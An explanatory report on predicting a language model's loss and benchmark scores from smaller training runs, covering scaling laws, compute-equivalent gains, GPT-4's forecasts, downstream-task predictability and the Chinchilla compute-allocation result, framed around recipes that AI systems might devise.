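# Forecasting an AI model's capabilities before training when AI systems choose its training methods

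## How developers predict a model before training it

Developers of large AI models usually estimate how capable a model will be before they train it. A frontier training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, so developers do not repeat runs to see what they produce. Instead, they train a series of much smaller models by the same method, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned run. Some safety decisions depend on the resulting estimate. The procedure works only if the large model is trained by the same method as the small ones, which is less likely to hold when AI systems find, select or rewrite the method.

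### Compute, pretraining and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). For a language model, it grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). A developer can use extra compute for a larger network, more text, or both. The recipe is everything else that defines the training: the architecture of the network, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the objective, the data mix, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment goes).

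Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large corpus from the ones before it, which produces a base model. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the resulting intelligence. Post-training then shapes what the model does. It includes both fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward.

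Developers usually measure pretraining by the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model, given "I", assigns a probability of 0.25 to "really", then 0.8 to "like" and 0.5 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, 0.77, is the loss on the sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

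Developers compute the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its base models, all computed on one fixed set of the company's own code. A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text it was computed on and which tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was used. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the uncertainty in a sentence over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better.

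### The scaling law and the ladder

As compute grows, loss falls along a curve regular enough to write down:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

In the formula L = E + A·C^(−b), L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "I really like", and even a perfect predictor could only give each its true probability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss exactly into the randomness of the text itself and the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Scale can shrink only the second part, the reducible loss, which is the term A·C^(−b). A sets how large the reducible loss is, and b, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

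The exponent b is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for a small modern transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and cite an earlier study that obtained 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/b), which is about 1,000 at an exponent of 0.1 and about 90 at 0.154. The formula is a fit to experiments with one recipe and is not guaranteed to hold beyond them, so the word "law" overstates its certainty.

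A scaling ladder is a series of training runs of increasing size that use the same recipe. For example, a developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP might first train four small models with 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and get losses of 2.50, 2.29, 2.13 and 2.00 (invented figures, though the exponent they imply is realistic). The loss falls by less at each step, so extending a straight line through the points would give too low a forecast. Subtracting a floor of 1.50 leaves reducible losses of 1.00, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50, each about 0.79 times the one before. This constant ratio for every tenfold increase in compute matches the formula, and because 0.79 is about 10^(−0.1), the exponent is 0.1. Three more tenfold increases bring the reducible loss down to 0.25, so the forecast loss for the large run, including the floor, is 1.75.

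The example treats the floor, E, as known, but developers have to estimate E, A and b together from the same few runs, and far above the floor the curve contains little information about where it will flatten. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) also bears on this difficulty, since a fit that ignores the floor holds only at a distance from it. In the invented ladder, a curve with a floor of 1.60 passes within 0.005 of all four points, a miss easily attributed to noise, and gives a forecast of 1.78. The forecast changes by only 0.03, but on the original curve that difference corresponds to a factor of three in compute.

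Writing the law in terms of C alone also assumes that the developer divides compute well between a larger network and more text, and the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differ on the best split. The small models used for the forecast must also share a training recipe with the large model. When OpenAI fitted a formula of this form to predict GPT-4's loss, it used small models trained "using the same methodology", according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

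### When the recipe changes

Researchers need a unit to measure how much a new training method improves on an old one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If the new method reaches a given loss with 10^22 FLOP and the old method needs 4 × 10^22, the gain is 4.

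Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the new recipe has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer can read its expected loss off the old curve at 4 × 10^25 FLOP without fitting a new curve. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a broader definition that also includes how many FLOP a dollar buys.

The shortcut is safe if the gain stays the same at every size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against compute as a line that a new recipe can either slide sideways or tilt. In the formula, sliding means a smaller A with the same b, and tilting means a different b. The table continues the invented example with one new recipe of each kind. The first has a gain of about 4 at every size. The second raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 and starts level with the old recipe at 10^19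 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, constant gain of 4 | Loss, higher exponent | Gain from the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 1.6 |
| 10^21 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.5 |
| 10^22 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 16 |

At 10^22 FLOP, both new recipes reach the same loss, so a developer who tests only at that scale measures a gain of 4 for each. At 10^25 FLOP, the recipe with the higher exponent has a gain of 16. A developer who assumes the gain is still 4 expects an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP from that recipe but gets 1.6 × 10^26.

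Training a full ladder of increasingly large models on the new recipe would reveal the mistake, since the gain quadruples between the bottom rung and the top. The mistake therefore requires either testing at too few sizes or a change that only starts to help at sizes above the ladder. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts advances by whether their benefit depends on compute, and its compute-dependent class includes methods that do little at the baseline size, or even make the model worse there, but help a great deal at larger sizes. Small-scale tests can also overstate a change's benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

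Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as activation functions, normalization and positional encodings, produced a gain below 2, and a transformer without a bundle of such later refinements had almost the same exponent as one with them. The large exception was the transformer itself. Epoch AI puts its gain in those experiments over the LSTM, the recurrent network that came before it, at 6.3 with 10^15 FLOP and 26 with 3 × 10^16. The gain grew fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold, though these runs were far smaller than those behind any commercial model. This history suggests that many gains are small and constant while a few grow with compute, which makes forecasting harder because the few that grow cause most of the error.

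Also, a developer who tests ten changes separately and multiplies the gains will probably overestimate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had measured one at a time, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

A recipe's gain also depends on which recipe it is compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with successive mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, on growing compute budgets. Their gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that effective compute also depends on the performance measure, so the same run can have one effective compute for loss and another for a coding test. Any figure therefore needs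 to be reported with its reference recipe and performance measure.

### From compute to dangerous capability

A forecast of loss is still some distance from anything that matters to safety. The full forecast is a chain with four links:

compute → effective compute → loss → benchmark score → dangerous capability

**Compute to effective compute.** This link assumes that the developer knows the gain at the size of the planned run. If the recipe is unchanged, the gain is 1. For a new recipe, the developer has to measure the gain on small runs or guess it from past trends, which are a poor guide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling halved every eight to nine months from 2012. Epoch AI's newer best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Both estimates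 describe the whole field and rest on patchy public data. A company that has tested its own recipe knows far more about it.

To predict loss from effective compute, a developer fits a curve to a series of small training runs. The developer assumes that the curve continues past the largest of these runs, that the fitted minimum loss is about right, and that the large run goes to plan. If a new training recipe has changed the curve's exponent, the old curve will give the wrong prediction. Fitting a new curve to a new series of small runs fixes this, but it takes compute and time, and it works only if the recipe then doesn't change before the large run starts.

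Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people care about how well it performs tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described loss as predictable but its connection to performance on individual tasks as unreliable. Forecasts have improved since then. The common approach predicts loss (or a similar proxy) from compute, then predicts accuracy from the proxy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that errors compound across these two steps and that fitting accuracy directly to compute extrapolates better. In their fit, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. They fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, predicted the accuracy of models up to 6.7 times larger on twelve benchmarks, and missed by about two percentage points on average. That is a good result, but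 the extrapolation was short, and the architecture, data mix and ratio of tokens to parameters were all held constant. Like the two-step approach, a direct fit assumes a fixed training recipe.

Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Cheaper techniques can also improve a model after its initial training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques, including tool use and better prompting,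 and estimated that most of them raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

The relation between loss and score also changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model loss, the score rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a developer who uses a loss-to-score relation fitted last year will underestimate the score of this year's model, even with a perfect loss forecast.

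The last link, from benchmark score to dangerous capability, assumes that a test score indicates what someone could do with the model, such as carry out a cyberattack or work on a pathogen. It is the least mathematical of the four links and perhaps the weakest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute an even more distant one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions. That would make scores overstate the danger, but scores can also understate it when users later add tools and techniques that the testers did not have.

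An error at any step in the forecast carries into the later steps. A developer that underestimates the gain from a new training recipe can do everything else correctly and still prepare for a less capable model than the one it trains.

### Why the forecast has to come first

Preparing for a new model takes time, and some preparations are useless if they come late. Testers need to know which dangerous abilities to look for and have to build tests hard enough to detect them. The model's weights (its trained parameters) are worth stealing as soon as they exist, so security adequate for the finished model has to be in place by then. Safeguards against misuse also have to be developed and tested. A developer therefore has to decide before training how much of this work to do, and several companies and laws base such duties on compute or expected capability. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that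 having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

Overestimating a model's capabilities wastes money and delays a product, while underestimating them leaves a strong model with protections meant for a weaker one, at least until someone notices the error.

Developers can partly replace the forecast with measurement. They can watch the loss during the run and stop if it falls faster than expected, and Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after its pretraining. Pachocki argues that a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". This seems right as a claim about measurement, since anyone can compute a base model's loss without knowing who or what devised the recipe. But measuring loss replaces only the part of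 the forecast that goes from compute to loss, and the result arrives when the model already exists or nearly does. Before the run, developers have only the ladder of smaller models, which describes a particular recipe.

Human researchers have always changed training recipes, sometimes without measuring the gains at full size. AI systems could make such changes more often, and many at once, leaving less time to train a new ladder of smaller models between versions. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The central question is how large a forecast's error can become when the recipe comes from AI systems and nobody has fully measured its gain, and whether the developer would discover the error before the model was finished.

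## GPT-4: a forecast that held because the recipe was fixed

The best-known successful forecast from a scaling ladder is the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI could not tune such a large training run by trial and error, so it put much of the project's effort into training software and optimization methods that would behave predictably as models grew. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes two forecasts that tested this predictability, one of loss and one of coding ability.

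OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extending it to GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The report calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began and used no results from that run, so it was a genuine forecast, but it came too late to inform the decision to start the run.

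The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model writes a short Python function and automatic tests check it. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed this relation:

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The average is over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form for accuracy. As an invented example, suppose k is 0.15 and the left side is 2.0 for the largest of these small models, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%. With a thousand times more compute, the left side falls by a factor of 2.8 to 0.71, which corresponds to a pass rate of 49%. If the large run also used a new recipe with an unmeasured compute-equivalent gain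 of 4, the pass rate would be 56%, and the forecast would be seven percentage points too low.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only where small models sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, estimating its pass rate takes a very large number of samples, and if it never solves the problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is undefined.

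The report also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when the outcome happened to point the other way. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they grew, so extending their curve would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

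### What the forecast depended on

The forecast depended mainly on the small models and GPT-4 sharing a training method, meaning that developers use one rule to choose the settings at every size. The settings themselves can differ, since a good learning rate for a small network can be a bad one for a large network. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, data, training compute and method, so outsiders cannot check how closely it followed such a rule.

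Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since published a comparable forecast along with the recipe. Its Delphi models range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP and share one data mix and one procedure for turning a compute budget into a model. The procedure includes a correction that halves the learning rate for each tenfold increase in training tokens. According to a model card from the series, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than that run, and the run's final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. On the invented ladder in the previous section, a 0.2% error in the loss at 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 15%.

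Even with a fixed recipe, a forecast can fail if the small runs cover too narrow a range of sizes or their results are too noisy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 small runs each, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agree near the data and predict well up to about one order of magnitude beyond it. Much further out, their predictions diverge because their estimates of the floor vary widely.

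OpenAI also chose to predict loss on a large body of code, partly because loss is less noisy than other measures. Post-training mattered less than it does now. The base version of GPT-4 and the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so a forecast of the base model was close to a forecast of the product, at least for exams. That is no longer a safe assumption with reasoning models.

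OpenAI could make its forecast without understanding why its recipe worked, because it ran the recipe on small models and then kept it unchanged for GPT-4. The same approach could work for a recipe devised by an AI system, provided that the recipe stayed unchanged for long enough to train both the small models and the large one.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

HumanEval is unusually helpful for forecasting because repeated attempts give a pass rate that changes gradually. Many benchmarks are instead multiple-choice, with each answer marked right or wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how predictability disappears between a model's loss and its multiple-choice score. The study used twelve benchmarks and five families of models, none above 13 billion parameters.

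A multiple-choice score starts from the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer. The scoring program then rescales this probability and those of the listed wrong answers to add up to 1, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when the calculation included the wrong answers, and fell again when the result was converted to right or wrong.

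A forecast of the correct answer's probability isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If a model gives the correct answer 0.4 on a four-way question and spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is right, but if one wrong answer gets all 0.6, the model is wrong. Scaling up doesn't remove this problem, because larger models tend to give more probability to plausible wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.3 to 1.2, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

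Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such reversals don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability between two wrong answers affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence, and found that it recovers little of the lost predictability. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question separately, but had not shown that this is feasible. Their argument doesn't apply to tests like HumanEval, which have no listed wrong answers, so it explains only some of the failures.

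### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an existing set of scaling experiments and sorted them by how the task score changed with validation loss. On 18 tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before jumping.

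The 39% figure is the share of tasks that scaled regularly, not the chance that a forecast will be right. Some of the irregular tasks may still follow a curve that a better method could extrapolate. For example, a task on which performance stays flat and then jumps may lie on an ordinary S-shaped curve, with all the small models at its lower end. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulty, and they describe their result as one about current practice.

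Their comparison of experimental set-ups is more worrying for a forecaster. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second set of experiments, which used some of the same training corpora but differed in details such as architecture and question format. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends in the two sets. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, showed a visible trend in one set but not in the other, apparently because the latter covered too narrow a range of losses.

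The choice of text for measuring loss can even reverse which training corpus looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored better when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on program code. A developer who keeps the corpus fixed can ignore this, because every model on the ladder has the same relation between loss and score. A developer who changes the corpus has to establish that relation again, even if the loss forecast is exact.

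### Better methods, with narrower uses

Later work gets better results by using more than one average loss and one simple curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's task scores will change during training. Its inputs are the scores so far and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 data sets.

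Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic fits, which map average loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic fits the true future loss, so their error came entirely from converting loss to accuracy. They also tested both methods on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones. Neither family was in the training data. NeuNeu remained more accurate on these models, while the logistic fits had about four times the error they had on familiar kinds of runs.

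Many of these scores barely move, so an average error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, always guessing the average score from the training data would be off by 3.9 points. The logistic fit is off by 3.6 and NeuNeu by 2.0. On BoolQ, NeuNeu is off by 5.3 points. Hu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, and they note that tasks requiring written answers may behave differently.

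NeuNeu also needs data from the first 20% of the run it predicts, so it can't help a developer decide what security to have in place before training, though it could help detect during the run that it is heading toward an unexpected result. Its uncertainty ranges are fairly well calibrated, since 77.6% of the true scores fell inside a band meant to contain 80%. About nine-tenths of its improvement over the logistic fits comes from learning how accuracy typically changes during training, and the rest from using information about individual tokens.

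Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found more direct evidence that generic loss predicts performance poorly across recipes. They ranked 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Ranking the models by loss on web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by actual score. Ranking them by a combination of statistics that compared their token predictions with expert solutions to the problems gave a correlation of 0.81. The models differed in both pretraining and post-training, which is the situation a developer faces after changing the recipe.

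Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what score a model can reach after post-training, given its pretraining compute. Using thousands of open-weight models, they drew a curve for each of six benchmarks that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. They fitted each curve to models from one period and counted how many from the next period scored below it. The periods ran from mid-2022 to March 2025, and the last three lasted only three months each.

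The curve stayed stable on four benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On each, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve drifted on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On both, too many newer models scored above the old curve.

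The two-point figure measures the share of models below the curve, not the error in a predicted score, so it can't be compared with NeuNeu's figure. A flat line that ignores compute missed its target share by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Using compute improved the forecast, but a fairly crude limit would also have remained reasonably accurate for about a quarter.

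Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best scores still fell below the old curves. The main exceptions were again in MATH, where scores improved mainly among models trained with the most compute. A gain that depends on scale would produce this pattern, but the data can't show which changes in training caused it. In a separate fit, the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models. Some of that rise may reflect longer training, because the fit holds the number of parameters constant but not the compute.

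OpenAI kept the recipe fixed and extrapolated to far more compute, while Zhang and colleagues let recipes change but checked each curve only within the range of compute they had used to fit it. Forecasting a frontier run with a new recipe requires extrapolating to more compute and accounting for the change in recipe at the same time. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of recipe could raise the attainable score at the same compute. They would detect this once the models exist, by finding too many of them above the curve, and would then fit a new curve.

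### The error that remains on a fixed recipe

The cleanest estimate of the remaining error comes from forecasts in which the ladder and the large model share both architecture and data. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. The researchers used the common two-step approach, with the loss on each task's correct answers as the proxy. The table gives their results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

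| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
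| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 |

The forecasts were off by 4.2 points on average. Six were off by less than four points, but those for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge were at least ten points too low. On those two, the forecast loss was too high and the conversion from loss to accuracy gave too low a result, so the errors added up. Bhagia and colleagues had already, and sensibly, excluded two benchmarks on which the small models did not improve steadily, so the average covers only tasks that looked predictable beforehand.

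On harder tasks, a forecast can be badly wrong even when it extrapolates over a much smaller increase in compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi models to predict accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The largest model scored 25.9%, but a standard fit to models with up to a tenth of its compute predicted a score 12 percentage points lower, about half the true figure. Marin had forecast the same run's loss to within 0.2%. Nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero on GSM8K, so their results gave almost no information about how accuracy would rise with compute.

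Van Adrichem and colleagues reduced the error by making the test easier in controlled steps. In the version that worked best on Delphi, they gave a stronger model the worked solution and added part of its next-token scores to those of the model under test. With this help, even weak models had accuracy above zero. They fitted one formula relating accuracy to compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to make the forecast. Using models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, they came within three points of its actual accuracy.

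That result depended on additional runs, which the researchers trained from different random starting points. Averaged over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the error was 3.3 points with the additional runs and 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. So even with the recipe unchanged, chance variation between small runs can move a forecast by several points. The method also requires verified solutions to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on mathematics and general knowledge, not on tests of dangerous capabilities.

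For a fixed recipe, a good ladder can predict loss to within a fraction of a percent and scores on well-behaved tasks to within about two points, but predictions for difficult tasks can be off by ten points or more. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably belong with the difficult tasks, since they are meant to detect abilities that small models lack. The larger errors in these ladders were also underestimates, which are worse for safety than overestimates.

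This background error can hide a change of recipe. In the HumanEval example, an unmeasured gain of 4 raised the score by seven points, which a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary forecasting error. On the invented loss curve at 10^25 FLOP, the same gain lowers the loss by nearly 2%, about nine times the error in Marin's forecast. A developer would therefore be much more likely to notice the gain from the loss than from the task scores, but only after the large run was under way.

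## Chinchilla: a scaling law that misdirected the largest models

A scaling ladder can accurately predict how one recipe will perform at a larger size without showing that a better recipe would do more with the same hardware. Between 2020 and 2022, a scaling law that fitted its data closely led several developers of very large language models to make them too large and train them on too little text.

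### Kaplan's rule for dividing compute

Training a transformer takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) looked for the best balance between model size and text, using models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

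The evidence looked strong, because loss followed the fitted laws across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of deviation at the largest scales. However, Kaplan and colleagues warned that they had no theory of where the laws would hold and that they might have failed to tune an important hyperparameter. They also found a contradiction in their results. Their rule increases training text so slowly as compute grows that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that much text allows. They estimated that this happens at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

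Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Developers kept enlarging their networks but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, so Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter. Applied literally to Gopher's compute, Kaplan's law gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, so DeepMind had moved in the direction the law recommended but not nearly as far.

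### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the model size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the losses:

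L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the floor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. At fixed compute, enlarging the network shrinks the first of these terms and increases the second. The best size is the point where a slightly larger network would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for that point gives:

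N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. For model size, the three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. For the amount of training text, they gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore increase both model size and training text by a factor of about three. At Gopher's budget, this means roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

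With the best division, the reducible loss falls as a simple power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β). However, many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. To predict such a model's loss, a forecaster needs to know N and D separately.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

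Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model size for Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
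| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TruthfulQA (10 examples given) | Avoiding common falsehoods | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions (64 examples given) | Factual questions | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a passage's last word | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 79.2 | 80.8 |
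| PIQA | Everyday physics | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla also exceeded human forecasts. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. Some of the surprise came earlier, because Gopher had already beaten their June 2022 forecast of 57.1%.

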